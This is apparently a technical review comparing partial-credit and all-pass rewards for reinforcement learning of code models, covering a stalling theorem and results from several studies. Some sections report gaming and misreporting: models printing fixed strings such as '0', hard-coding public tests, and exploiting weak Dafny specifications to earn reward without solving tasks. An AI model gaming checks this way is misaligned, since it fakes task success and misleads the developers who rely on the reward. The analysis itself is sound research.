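Like the reversal rate, the conflict rate has no chance baseline. If chance alone decided which 8 of a group's 16 programs scored above the mean, a group with 4 repairable programs and 12 with a wrong approach would have a conflict about 96% of the time. With only one repairable program, the figure would be 50%. The 57.4% rate therefore shows that conflicts are common, but it does not show that the pass rate is a poor guide.

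The figure also depends on the judge and its instructions, which the researchers varied as they had for the reversal rate.

| Instructions to the judge | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.4% | 23.0% |
| Pass rate left out | 41.9% | 26.6% |
| Strong evidence required for the label "harmful" | 21.7% | 21.5% |
| More sceptical about near misses | 38.9% | 23.8% |

The published figure is the highest of the eight. Even among groups where the judge found both types of program, the share with a conflict ranges from 40% to 71%. Li and colleagues conclude that the conflict does not depend on a particular judge or set of instructions. They are right that it exists regardless, but estimates of how often it occurs differ by a factor of almost three.

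### One reference and one step

The probe's near-zero result doesn't depend on these labels, but the probe follows only one reference solution, which DeepSeek-R1 wrote. An update might make other correct programs more likely without changing the probability of the reference. The policy might also be very unlikely to write a solution in DeepSeek-R1's style, even if it was getting closer to a solution of its own.

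Li and colleagues don't answer this objection directly. Their control groups partly address it, since the probe does detect movement when a group contains a correct program. But that program was a rewritten version of the reference, so it was probably much more similar to the reference than an independent solution would be. A stronger test would repeat the probe with several different correct programs for each task, including some that the policy wrote later in training. The study also leaves out tasks that DeepSeek-R1 could not solve.

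The probe is also limited because it covers one step on one task, while training made hundreds of updates, each combining many tasks. Li and colleagues acknowledge that many steps may have cumulative effects that a single step does not reveal. They defend the probe as a test of whether the pass-rate signal points towards full correctness at the moment of the update.

Related research gives some support for extrapolating from single steps. The probe follows Ren and Sutherland's method for studying how training on one example changes a model's predictions for another. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which applies the method to chat models that refuse harmless requests, divides this effect into factors, one of which measures how similar the two examples are for the model. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that this similarity stays relatively stable during training,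 using a model that recognises handwritten digits as its example. According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better*, Ren and Sutherland found that the relative influence of one example on another also stays roughly stable during language model fine-tuning.

Stable similarity between fixed examples does not settle the question, because the examples change during reinforcement learning. Once an update makes program B more common, the next groups contain more copies and variants of B, and one of them may include the missing branch. The first update might therefore make program A easier to find later, even if it barely changes A's probability. Supporters of partial credit expect this kind of gradual progress, which a full training run can detect but a single-step probe cannot. In the full training runs of Li and colleagues, rewarding the pass rate did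 not reliably produce better final scores than the all-pass reward.

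## When training settles on partly correct programs

Partial credit can help over many updates only if the policy, after learning to write partly correct programs often, shifts to correct ones. Shang and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, this shift can take arbitrarily long even though the correct program always earns the highest reward. The policy first concentrates on a partly correct program that starts out much more probable than the correct one.

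The theorem by Skalse and colleagues left open whether training ever raises a partial reward while making success less likely. The stalling result describes a case where the standard update does this.

### One step with three programs

Suppose a policy can write only three programs for a task. The correct one has a probability of 1% and earns a reward of 1, a partly correct one has a probability of 60% and earns 0.5, and a wrong one has a probability of 39% and earns 0.

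The policy gives each program a score, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The simplest case is one in which the programs have nothing in common, so changing one logit leaves the others alone. The exact policy gradient, which is the average update over everything the policy might write, then changes the logit of program $y$ at the rate $\pi(y)A(y)$. Here $A(y)$ is the program's reward minus the policy's average reward. The factor $\pi(y)$ appears because a program contributes to the update only as often as the policy writes it. The log-probability changes at the rate

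$$\frac{d}{dt}\log \pi(y) = \pi(y)A(y) - \sum_z \pi(z)^2 A(z).$$

The sum is the average change in the logits, weighted by probability. A program becomes more probable only if its logit rises faster than that average.

| Program | Probability | Advantage, partial credit | Change in log-probability, partial credit | Change in log-probability, all-pass reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1% | +0.69 | −0.014 | +0.015 |
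| Partly correct | 60% | +0.19 | +0.093 | −0.001 |
| Wrong | 39% | −0.31 | −0.142 | +0.001 |

With partial credit, the correct program has by far the largest advantage. But the partly correct program is 60 times as probable, so its logit rises by 0.114 per unit of time, compared with 0.007 for the correct program. The correct program's logit rises by less than the weighted average of 0.021, so the probability of solving the task falls during this step even though the expected reward rises.

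If the partly correct program earns $c$ instead of 0.5, the correct program's log-probability changes at a rate of about $0.0149 - 0.0587c$, so in this example it rises when $c$ is below about 0.25. When $c$ is 0.93, the pass rate of the FizzBuzz program that lacks one branch, it falls almost three times as fast as at 0.5.

With a credit of 0.5, the partly correct program keeps a positive advantage past the first step, until the wrong program has become rarer than the correct one. Solving the equations forward in time shows that the correct program's probability falls from 1% to about 0.3%, by which point the partly correct program's probability is about 99%. The policy then recovers, but takes about ten times as long to reach a 50% success rate as it would under the all-pass reward.

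### The stalling theorem

Shang and colleagues' theorem covers a single task with a finite set of possible outputs. It makes these assumptions:

- The policy is a softmax over logits that are linear in its parameters, and the feature vectors that describe the outputs are perpendicular and of equal length.
- Training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps.
- One output is best, one is mediocre with a positive reward, and all the others share a reward of zero or less.
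- The best output starts with a very small probability. The bad ones together start with between 5% and 10% of the mediocre output's reward, so a mediocre reward of 0.5 means a probability between 2.5% and 5%.

The theorem compares two training runs from the same starting point. The mediocre output keeps its reward in the first run and gets the lowest reward in the second. For any length of time $T$, if the best output starts out improbable enough, the first run takes at least $T$ longer than the second to come close to the best possible reward.

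In the main version of the result, the graded reward is the true one, so withholding the reward for mediocre outputs is an error that happens to help. In a corollary that fits program synthesis better, only the best output has real value, so partial credit is the error.

The proof follows the race between logits in the three-program example. Let $p$ be the starting probability of the best output.

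1. With partial credit, the mediocre output's logit rises much faster, and the best output's probability falls. It keeps falling at least until everything other than the mediocre output has a combined probability of order $p^{14/13}$, which is smaller than $p$.
2. When one output has nearly all the probability, the gradient almost vanishes. Leaving this state takes a time of order $p^{-14/13}$ or more.
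3. Without partial credit, the mediocre output's advantage is negative throughout. The policy moves directly towards the best output, in a time of order $p^{-1}$ or less.

As $p$ shrinks, the difference between the two times grows without limit. Earlier research showed that a policy takes a long time to leave such a state, but did not show when training would drive the policy into it.

Partial credit initially increases the variance of the reward, which researchers often take as a sign of a useful training signal. In the three-program example, the initial variance is 0.064 with partial credit and 0.010 with the all-pass reward. Shang and colleagues point out the same pattern in their theorem, where the slower run starts with the higher variance, which collapses later as the policy concentrates on the mediocre output.

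The formal conditions are much more extreme than the example. With rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, the correct program must start with a probability below about eight in a million, and the partly correct one at about 95% or more. The proven bounds are also loose. For a target expected reward of 0.75, the lower bound on the slow run exceeds the upper bound on the fast one only if $p$ is below roughly $10^{-60}$. The evidence for stalling at ordinary probabilities therefore comes from simulations. In one, with rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the best output started at 5% and the mediocre one at 50%, and the policy concentrated on the mediocre output and stagnated.

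A further assumption, that there is only one mediocre output, fits code less well. Suppose the 60% in the example were split among 60 unrelated programs with a probability of 1% each, and the 39% among 39 more such programs. The average change in the logits would then be zero, and the correct program's log-probability would rise by 0.007 per unit of time. No single competitor would be probable enough to rise faster. A language model spreads its probability over a vast number of texts, so training stalls only if many partly correct programs become more probable together. This can happen when they are variants of one another, so stalling depends heavily on how similar the programs are.

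### Similar programs

If outputs have features in common, each one also moves the logits of the others. The logit of output $y$ changes at the rate

$$\sum_z \pi(z)A(z)\,\langle \phi(z), \phi(y)\rangle,$$

where $\phi(y)$ is the output's feature vector and the angle brackets stand for the inner product. As in the gradient probe, a positive inner product means that raising one output also raises the other.

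Shang and colleagues analysed both positive and negative inner products between the mediocre and best outputs. If the inner product is negative, every update towards the mediocre output directly lowers the probability of the best one. The policy then takes longer to reach the best output, and from some starting points it never does, even though the model has parameters that would give that output a probability close to 1.

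A positive inner product can remove the problem. In the range the researchers analysed, the best output's probability never falls, and the time needed is again of order $p^{-1}$. If the two outputs are very similar, withholding credit is harmful because the update that lowers the mediocre output's probability also lowers the best one's, so the policy never gets close to the highest reward. The same partial credit can therefore be harmful or necessary, depending on which program receives it.

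In the FizzBuzz example, program D shares almost all its text with the correct program, while program C shares only the last line. By this reasoning, D deserves credit and C does not, even though C has the higher pass rate. However, shared text is only a rough guide to similarity inside a model, and a developer can't determine the relevant inner products from the test results.

### What sampling changes

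A real training run estimates the gradient from sampled programs. At a success rate of 1%, about 85% of groups of 16 contain no correct program, so the all-pass reward gives no signal for them. Under the theorem's conditions, with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, at most one group in about 8,000 would contain a correct program. The theorem therefore guarantees an advantage for the all-pass reward only when correct programs are so rare that the reward almost never gives a signal.

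A group without a signal wastes computing time but doesn't push the policy the wrong way. When the all-pass reward does give a signal, it favours only correct programs. Under partial credit, a group of partly correct and wrong programs pushes the policy towards the partly correct ones, which causes stalling. This can happen even when the group contains a correct program. For example, in a group with 1 correct, 10 partly correct and 5 wrong programs, GRPO gives the correct program an advantage of 2.24 and each partly correct program 0.45, for a total of 4.47 across the ten.

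How long a developer can wait depends on the number of samples per task. If a run samples 160 programs for a task, the chance that at least one is correct is 80% when the success rate is 1%, but only 1.6% when it is 0.01%. At the lower rate, the all-pass reward will probably never give a signal on that task. Shang and colleagues found similar stalling in simulations with sampled gradients, but their finding doesn't help a policy that never samples a correct program.

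Successes on other tasks can partly make up for the lack of reward on tasks a model fails. In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) trained models to write less common programming languages using an all-pass reward. On their training problems, Qwen3-4B initially wrote a correct Fortran program in only 158 of about 172,000 attempts (0.09%), and the reward was zero for the first several steps. Over the whole run, however, 6.64% of the programs were correct, and the model's score on a separate benchmark rose from about 0% to 15%. The training prompts included tips on Fortran, and many of the early failures were probably basic language errors, which recur across tasks. Learning an algorithm for one task may not help as much with others.

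### Learning one constraint out of two

Shang and colleagues tested the idea on a language model by training Qwen3-1.7B to follow instructions. They took ordinary prompts and added two constraints to each, such as starting the response with a verb. All the prompts in a dataset had the same pair of constraints, and a response counted as correct only if it satisfied both.

The model was trained with GRPO under two rewards. The first gave 0.5 for each satisfied constraint, and the second gave 1 if both constraints were satisfied and 0 otherwise. Each constraint serves as a test, so the first reward is the fraction of the two tests passed.

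When the model initially satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one. In those cases, the all-or-nothing reward led it to learn both, and faster. When the model initially satisfied the two constraints about equally often, both rewards tended to work well.

For some pairs with very unequal starting rates, however, the model quickly learned both constraints under partial credit, even where it failed under the all-or-nothing reward. A large difference in difficulty is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't determine the outcome. The outcome may also depend on how similar the constraints are, that is, whether responses that satisfy the easier one have features that help with the harder one. The experiment didn't measure this.

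Shang and colleagues conclude that partial credit can help or harm. They advise developers to consider the structure of the task and what the model can already do, and they suggest rewards that change during training. Their experiment has only two constraints per prompt and involves no code. Meeting the last constraint adds 0.5 to the reward, whereas a program that passes 59 of 60 tests already earns 0.98 and gains only about 0.02 by passing the last one.

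Yamashita and colleagues trained a policy on FizzBuzz, and it learned to pass nearly all the tests but not the one for the number divisible by both divisors.

### Credit for running and printing

Staged credit rewards a program for steps such as valid syntax or running without errors, which are easy to complete without attempting the task. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues tried such a reward for Lua, another less common language. A program that ran without an error but gave a wrong output earned 0.2, and one that passed every test still earned 1.

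During training, the average reward from the 0.2 partial credit rose clearly faster than the reward from full passes. In the programs that the researchers inspected, the model often labelled its answer a "draft" and wrote code that ignored the problem, for example by printing a fixed string such as "0". Similarly, when they gave credit for passing only the public tests, models hard-coded those tests. The researchers dropped partial credit from their method.

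| Reward | Score on a LiveCodeBench variant | Score on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| All-pass | 23.00 | 24.76 |
| With 0.2 for a wrong answer, run 1 | 18.57 | 13.33 |
| With 0.2 for a wrong answer, run 2 | 20.16 | 15.62 |

The difference in the first column is weaker evidence than it looks, because two other all-pass runs with the same group size and sampling temperature scored 19.87 and 21.58, which makes the ranges overlap. Those two runs may have used an earlier version of the training problems, however. The gap on the held-out problems is much larger, but that set has only 105 problems and the comparison includes only one all-pass run. The fixed strings are more direct evidence because they show what the model learned to do to get partial credit.

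Printing a fixed string can earn a higher average reward than a genuine attempt, even though it earns only a fifth of the full reward. Suppose that a genuine attempt succeeds with probability $s$, crashes with probability $k$ and otherwise gives a wrong answer. Success earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0.2 and a crash earns nothing, so the expected reward is $s + 0.2(1-s-k)$. This exceeds 0.2 only if $s$ is greater than $k/4$. If genuine attempts crash more than four times as often as they succeed, printing "0" earns a higher reward on average. Lowering the credit for a wrong answer makes this less likely.

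The reward scale in *SecureCodeRL* gives 0.6 for printing any output, which makes printing a fixed string far more rewarding. Before reinforcement learning, 45% of the model's programs in the evaluation had valid syntax. Even if all of them had been correct, the average reward would have been 0.45, less than the 0.6 for printing "0" on every task.

About 25% of the failed programs the paper analyzed printed nothing, often because they computed a value but never printed it. For those programs, the scale's credit for printing rewards a real fix. But a program that prints a constant gets the same reward as one that prints its computed answer, unless the tests distinguish them.

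The reported results can't show which effect was stronger. The evaluation covered 20 prompts per model. The best model trained with reinforcement learning wrote valid syntax for 60% of them, and one of its programs passed at least one test. Two other reinforcement-learning variants fell to 15% and 25% valid syntax. The paper leaves a comparison with an all-pass reward to future work. The published average rewards don't help either, because they are lower than the staged scale allows at the reported rates of valid syntax, even though they combine the staged score with a security score that was perfect for every program.

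### Stalling and reward hacking

The models that Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues trained were stalling, although they say the models learned to abuse the partial reward. A correct program earned five times as much as the fixed string, so a policy that could reliably write correct programs would have earned more by doing so. In reward hacking, as the term is used here, a wrong program earns at least as much as a correct one, so the reward does not favor switching to the correct one.

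Stalling and reward hacking look different during training. A policy that stalls on a credit of 0.2 or 0.5 has an average reward well below the maximum, and the failure is visible in its rate of full passes. Under reward hacking, the reward can approach its maximum while the programs remain wrong, so the developer needs an independent check to notice the failure. Changing the partial credit can help with stalling, but not with wrong programs that pass every test, because they also earn 1 under the all-pass reward.

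Reward hacking is possible even with formal verification. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained open models to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The programmer writes a formal specification of what the program must do, and the verifier checks a proof that the program meets it on every input, not just the tested ones. But the specification may still omit requirements. For example, if a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

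In Tan's first experiments, the verified reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. Inspection showed that models were exploiting weak specifications instead of implementing the intended solutions, so the rise did not show that they had become better at writing verified software. Tan then removed tasks with incomplete or exploitable specifications and let the model revise its programs after feedback from the verifier. On the remaining tasks, the share of programs that passed verification rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. The two results are not directly comparable, because both the tasks and the training method changed. The second is better evidence of real improvement, but it still depends on how well the remaining specifications express what the programs should do.

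## Whether partial credit raises the number of solved tasks

If partial credit helps, a model trained with the pass-rate reward should end up solving more tasks than a copy trained on the same tasks with the all-pass reward. Researchers can test this directly. Partial credit could misrank many programs and still produce this result, so the final number of solved tasks matters more than any single step of the mechanism.

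### Three models on competition problems

Li and colleagues made this comparison four times. They trained three base models with GRPO and also trained one of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with RLOO. That model and Qwen3-4B write out their reasoning before they answer, while the third, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, does not. The training set had 2,641 problems from LeetCode, a website for practising programming, and 880 from LiveCodeBench. The test set had 403 more recent problems from the same two sources.

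The two runs in each pair differed only in their reward formula. In each run's 768 updates, the model saw each training problem about 14 times and wrote about 220 programs for it in total. After training, the researchers sampled 16 programs for each test problem. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Base model and algorithm | Pass@1, all-pass reward | Pass@1, pass-rate reward | Pass@16, all-pass reward | Pass@16, pass-rate reward |
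|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

Pass@1 differs by at most 0.3 points between the pass-rate and all-pass rewards in three of the four comparisons, and is 2.2 points lower with the pass-rate reward in the fourth. Pass@16 is lower with the pass-rate reward in all four, by 1.7 to 2.3 points. Scoring the LeetCode and LiveCodeBench problems separately gives eight comparisons on pass@16, and the all-pass reward has the higher score in seven and ties in one.

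The pass@16 result counts more against partial credit. If the pass-rate reward helped a model solve hard tasks for the first time, the new solutions would probably be rare at first, perhaps one in 16 samples, and would raise pass@16 well before they had much effect on pass@1. In the first row of the table, however, the model trained with the pass-rate reward solved slightly more problems per attempt but fewer distinct problems in 16 attempts, so it must have solved a narrower range of problems more reliably.

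None of these differences is large. Li and colleagues report the outcome on each test problem for one pair of runs, which trained the DeepSeek model with GRPO. Both versions solved 216 problems and neither solved 164. The all-pass version alone solved 15, and the pass-rate version alone solved 8. If a coin toss had decided each of those 23 problems, a split at least this uneven would occur about 21% of the time. The agreement between the four comparisons is better evidence than any one of them, but all four use the same test problems and two use the same base model. The scores also have no error bars.

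### An early lead that fades

For the DeepSeek model trained with GRPO, the pass-rate reward was clearly ahead early in training, but the all-pass reward then caught up, and the two curves ended close together. Under RLOO, the early lead was much smaller.

Which reward wins such a comparison can therefore depend on when training stops. A developer who can only do a short run might reasonably choose the pass rate because it gives faster early gains. But a short experiment would make partial credit look better than it does after 768 updates.

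GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which may explain the early lead. Li and colleagues attribute the lack of a lasting gain to the weak and conflicting updates they found in groups where no program passed every test.

They tested premise 4 most directly by comparing the training problems that the two DeepSeek models learned to solve. They counted a problem as solved if at least one sampled program passed every test.

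| Outcome on the training problems | Number of problems |
|---|---|
| Both models solved it | 2,650 |
| Neither model solved it | 774 |
| Only one of the models solved it | 97 |

The two models agree on 97% of the problems. On the 97 problems where they disagree, the split is almost even, with one model solving 52 and the other 45. The pass-rate version solved only about 6% of the problems that the all-pass version failed. Two runs with the same reward would also disagree on some problems by chance, so even this small difference may not come from the reward.

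The high agreement is partly expected, because easy problems get solved under either reward. The 774 unsolved problems are more informative, because partial credit had the most room to help there. The pass-rate version trained on each of them about 14 times and still produced no program that passed every test when the researchers checked.

Li and colleagues used the same learning rate and other settings for every reward so that only the reward would differ. The pass-rate reward might do better with settings tuned for it. All the problems were competition-style Python tasks, so the results may not carry over to agents that work on whole software projects.

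### Short exercises and repeated runs

Yamashita and colleagues compared the same two rewards while testing a new training method. They used smaller models and ran each MBPP experiment with three random seeds. They trained with GRPO and with REINFORCE++, a similar algorithm that scales rewards over the whole batch instead of within each rollout group. The table shows the percentage of test problems for which the answer built by always taking the most probable next token passed every test. The figures after ± are standard deviations over the three seeds. The APPS results are for its introductory problems and come from one run each.

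| Problems and model | Algorithm | Before training | All-pass reward | Pass-rate reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, Qwen3-0.6B | GRPO | 30.0 | 41.5 ± 1.0 | 42.5 ± 0.6 |
| MBPP, Qwen3-0.6B | REINFORCE++ | 30.0 | 40.3 ± 1.7 | 38.5 ± 1.1 |
| MBPP, Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 62.4 | 66.5 ± 0.3 | 66.6 ± 0.5 |
| MBPP, Qwen3-4B | REINFORCE++ | 62.4 | 64.8 ± 1.7 | 64.5 ± 1.2 |
| APPS, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct | GRPO | 20.5 | 23.6 | 23.3 |
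| APPS, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct | REINFORCE++ | 20.5 | 24.3 | 23.2 |

The pass-rate reward scores higher in two rows and lower in four. For the smallest model, it scores a point higher under GRPO but almost two points lower under REINFORCE++, so whether it helps depends on the algorithm.

The spread between seeds also helps in interpreting experiments with only one run per reward. If scores vary by one or two points from seed to seed, two single runs can easily differ by two points by chance. If the models of Li and colleagues varied as much, their pass@1 result for Qwen3-4B could be luck.

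MBPP is a weak test of partial credit, however. Before training, Qwen3-0.6B passed every test on 30.0% of the problems, and it passed 34.4% of the tests on average. Its failing programs must therefore have passed only about 6% of their tests on average, compared with about 19% on APPS. The two rewards differ only when a failing program passes some tests, so they can hardly differ on MBPP. Intermediate pass rates were common in the experiments of Li and colleagues, so partial credit could affect the reward much more there.

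Yamashita and colleagues also report the average share of tests passed on new problems. The pass-rate reward trains models to increase this share, but the model trained with the all-pass reward had the higher average in five of the six comparisons, although never by more than 1.9 points.

The researchers then trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on hard problems from AceCode, another collection of programming tasks, and tested it on HumanEval and a version of MBPP. Each benchmark has an original test suite and a larger one, which gives four scores. The two rewards tied on two of these scores, and the all-pass reward led by two problems on each of the others.

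### Longer test suites and several attempts

Wang and colleagues used problems with far more tests, an average of 104 each. Their training set contained 7,436 problems from TACO. Qwen3-8B again had up to four attempts at each problem and received test results between attempts. The table gives pass@1 in per cent on five benchmarks. The Codeforces problems come from a competitive-programming website, and BigCodeBench tests whether a model can follow complex instructions and call functions from many software libraries.

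| Benchmark | All-pass reward | Pass-rate reward |
|---|---|---|
| Codeforces | 31.6 | 29.4 |
| BigCodeBench, full set | 60.9 | 59.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 30.5 | 29.6 |
| BigCodeBench, hard subset | 43.3 | 43.5 |
| HumanEval with additional tests | 91.2 | 91.7 |

The pass-rate reward did worse than the all-pass reward on three benchmarks and marginally better on two. It fell furthest behind on Codeforces. The untrained model scored 22.7 there, and training with the pass-rate reward improved that score only about three quarters as much as training with the all-pass reward.

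These two runs differed in how they assigned credit across attempts as well as in the reward formula. The all-pass reward applied to the whole series of attempts, so a failed first attempt shared the credit if a later one succeeded. The pass-rate reward scored each attempt separately, so a first attempt that failed many tests but led the model to the right idea got no credit for the later success. This difference may explain part of the loss, but separate scoring is not always harmful, since a reweighted form of partial credit that also used it beat the all-pass reward on Codeforces. Like Li and colleagues' comparison, this one has no error bars.

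### When almost nothing succeeds at first

In all the experiments so far, the base model could already solve a fair share of the problems. Partial credit should matter more when the model so rarely writes a program that passes every test that the all-pass reward has almost nothing to reinforce.

Yamashita and colleagues created this situation with FizzBuzz. Their policy, which was not a language model, filled in the three branches of a fixed program by choosing a divisor from 2 to 60 and one of the three words for each branch. Only two of the roughly 5.5 million possible programs are correct for the standard game. A policy that chose at random would produce an average of 0.2 correct programs in a full training run of 512,000.

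The researchers tested each reward with five seeds on three versions of the game. The table shows how many runs reached a 90% probability of writing a correct program.

| Divisors | All-pass reward | Pass-rate reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 5 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 3 and 7 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 3 and 11 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

This result supports premise 4. Partial credit led to complete solutions in seven of 15 runs, whereas the all-pass reward never did. A steady signal was not enough in the other eight runs, and the order of the branches may be one reason. A correct program must test for divisibility by both numbers first, so a policy that has learned to put "Fizz" in the first branch has to undo that choice before it can succeed.

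The fixed template probably makes partial credit more useful than it would be for a language model. Every program has the same three slots, so the policy can keep a correct branch while it learns to fill the other slots. A language model can generate a completely different structure each time.

The same researchers found a large gain from partial credit outside programming. They trained Qwen3-0.6B on mathematics problems with added instructions about the form of the answer, then counted how often it solved the problem and followed every instruction. Before this training, it did both for about 6% of the prompts, whether or not it wrote out its reasoning first. With reasoning, the all-pass reward raised this to 22.6% and the pass-rate reward to 30.7%. Without reasoning, the all-pass reward raised it to 20.2% and the pass-rate reward to 19.3%. The starting rates were nearly equal, so a low starting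 rate alone can't predict whether partial credit will help.

### Partial credit for proofs

The largest gain for partial credit in code comes from rewarding progress on proofs instead of passed tests. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to satisfy an automatic program verifier. The verifier breaks a specification into proof obligations, such as showing that an index never falls outside its array or that the output has a required property.

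Under their reward, a submission earned between 0 and 1 point for the weighted share of obligations it met, and another 2 points if the whole program passed verification. It lost points if it changed the specification or told the verifier to assume something it should have proved. The model could work on a task for up to 20 turns and read the verifier's error reports along the way.

The largest improvement was on SWE-Proof, a set of tasks based on changes to real Python projects. The model received a correct program with its specification and had to add the annotations that the verifier needs, such as a property that stays true through every round of a loop. Training raised the share of new tasks that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B completed from 3.1% to 68.8%. The paper lists 58 test tasks, but neither percentage matches a whole number of tasks out of 58. They do match 1 and 22 out of 32. With either total,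 the rise is far too large to be due to chance.

Ma and colleagues consider this their clearest evidence that partial credit can sustain training when almost nothing succeeds. But they ran their all-or-nothing control on a different collection, so the SWE-Proof figures do not show how much of the rise came from partial credit. An all-or-nothing reward might also have worked. They sampled eight attempts per task, and if each attempt had a 3.1% chance of success, about 22% of the groups would contain at least one success. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues trained a model to write Fortran with an all-pass reward, and it improved from a much lower starting rate of 0.09%.

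The smaller models in the same study also received partial credit throughout training on the SWE-Proof task, but did not learn to complete proofs. The model with 1.7 billion parameters never completed a test task. Those with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters peaked at between 1.7% and 3.4% of test tasks and had fallen back to zero by the end of training.

The control used DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs. Ma and colleagues trained the 35-billion-parameter model with a reward of 1 for a sound, verified program and 0 for anything else. They kept the number of training steps and the other settings the same. The table shows the percentage of new tasks completed.

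| Task | Before training | All-or-nothing reward | Reward with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the annotations to a correct program | 67.4 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Write the program and the annotations | 66.1 | 71.0 | 93.5 |

The gap is 2 of 129 tasks on the first task and 28 of 124 on the second. The untrained model failed 42 of those 124 tasks. The all-or-nothing reward reduced failures by 6, and partial credit reduced them by 34. Premise 4 predicts improvement on tasks that the model initially fails. Neither chance nor reporting each run's best checkpoint on the test tasks is likely to explain a gap this large.

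On the second task, each run also used a separately trained helper model to rewrite the annotations. The helper was trained with the same type of reward as its run, so the two runs differed in their helpers as well as their rewards. But the helper can't explain the result, because a run with partial credit and no helper still reached 88.7%.

The penalties are harder to rule out as a cause of the gain. Before training, between 10% and 45% of submissions on DafnyBench, depending on model size, failed the check for changed specifications and unproved assumptions. The partial-credit reward scored these submissions lower than an incomplete proof that passed the check, while the control scored both 0. Some of the gain may therefore come from discouraging invalid submissions more strongly. A third run, with the penalties but without credit for individual obligations, would separate the two effects.

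This reward also avoids a major weakness of the pass rate, which increases very little when a program passes the last test of a long suite. A finished proof scores at least 2 and an unfinished one at most 1, so completing the last obligation always raises the reward substantially. The DafnyBench result is therefore good evidence that some form of partial credit can help a larger model solve more tasks completely, but it does not show that a plain pass rate would do the same.

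Model size may matter less than how often the model succeeds on its training tasks. The code comparisons of the two plain rewards used models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. A larger model would solve more of the same problems, so fewer of its rollout groups would lack a full-pass program and partial credit would add less. Partial credit could help more again if developers gave the larger model harder problems. That model's partly correct programs might also be easier to develop into complete ones, as the contrast between the 35-billion-parameter model and the smaller ones on SWE-Proof suggests.

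### What builders chose

Developers have to choose a reward without knowing whether partial credit helps, and they often choose for practical reasons. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes a software-engineering agent built on Qwen3-32B. To "keep things simple", its reward was 1 if the agent's changes passed a selected sample of a project's tests within five minutes and 0 otherwise. In 200 training steps, the agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 23% to 42%. An all-pass reward can therefore train a fairly large model on long tasks, but this result does not show whether partial credit would have done better.

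The developers also tried two other collections of training tasks, with limited improvement. On those collections, the model often failed every attempt at a task, which is the problem that partial credit is meant to solve. Together AI reports that the final collection worked best because it let the model progress gradually to harder problems. The developers dealt with the failures by choosing different tasks and left the reward unchanged.

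Luo, Tan and colleagues, who trained the 14-billion-parameter model DeepCoder, also put much of their effort into selecting tasks. They found that some popular collections had flawed or missing tests, which produced misleading rewards or none at all and made training unstable. They kept only problems with an official solution that passed every test.

Several other projects used the pass rate as the reward, but their success is weak evidence that it helps. According to Li and colleagues, neither PRIME nor CURE studied the effect of the pass rate separately, and MiMo evaluated its weighted version only briefly, as one part of a larger training method. The pass rate may have contributed little to these systems' final scores, and an all-pass reward might have produced better ones.

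Wu and colleagues had a different reason for choosing the pass rate for X-Coder. They wanted to limit the damage from wrong expected outputs. The experiments by Li and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues barely test this argument, because both teams trained on previously checked problems. The pass rate could still lead to more solved problems when tests are unreliable, even if it offers no advantage when they are sound.

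## Reward designs that change the ordering

Several research groups have tried to improve on the plain pass rate, which did not reliably beat the all-pass reward on programming tasks. Some give hard tests more weight, and others use partial credit for only part of the training run. A third approach keeps partial rewards far below the reward for a full pass. A fourth does not add up test results, and trains only on pairs of programs in which one passes every test the other passes and at least one more.

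The FizzBuzz programs are useful for comparing these designs. Program A is correct, B lacks the branch for multiples of 15, C returns its input unchanged, D is correct except for its last line, and E always prints "FizzBuzz".

### Giving hard tests more weight

Li and colleagues report that the developers of Xiaomi's MiMo sort tests by difficulty and spread partial credit across the parts of a problem, so the reward is in effect a weighted sum of the tests passed. Li and colleagues tested their own version. Three models of different ability wrote solutions to each problem, and the researchers measured how often the solutions passed each test, giving more weight to the results of stronger models. Within each problem, roughly the third of the tests with the lowest pass rates counted as hard, the top third as easy and the rest as medium. The reward was the weighted share of tests passed, with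 larger weights for harder tests.

The weighted reward did not improve on the all-pass reward. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, trained with GRPO, reached 40.4% pass@1 and 55.3% pass@16 with the weighted reward, compared with 40.6% and 57.6% with the all-pass reward.

This tests MiMo's reward only indirectly, because MiMo's developers have not published the key details and Li and colleagues call their version a best-effort approximation. They also label each test's difficulty relative to the other tests for the same problem. A problem whose solve rates run from 0.70 to 0.75 therefore has tests labeled easy, medium and hard, just like one whose solve rates run from 0.05 to 0.95.

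### Correcting for the number of easy tests

Wang and colleagues argue that difficulty weights are not enough when easy tests greatly outnumber hard ones, because many small weights can add up to more than a few large ones. In their example, a suite has 100 easy tests with a solve rate of 0.95 and 10 hard tests with a solve rate of 0.20. One program passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones, while another passes 50 easy tests and 5 hard ones. If a test with solve rate $\rho$ has the weight $e^{-2\rho}$, each easy test counts 0.15 and each hard test 0.67. The first program still scores higher, with 13.5 to the second's 10.8 or so.

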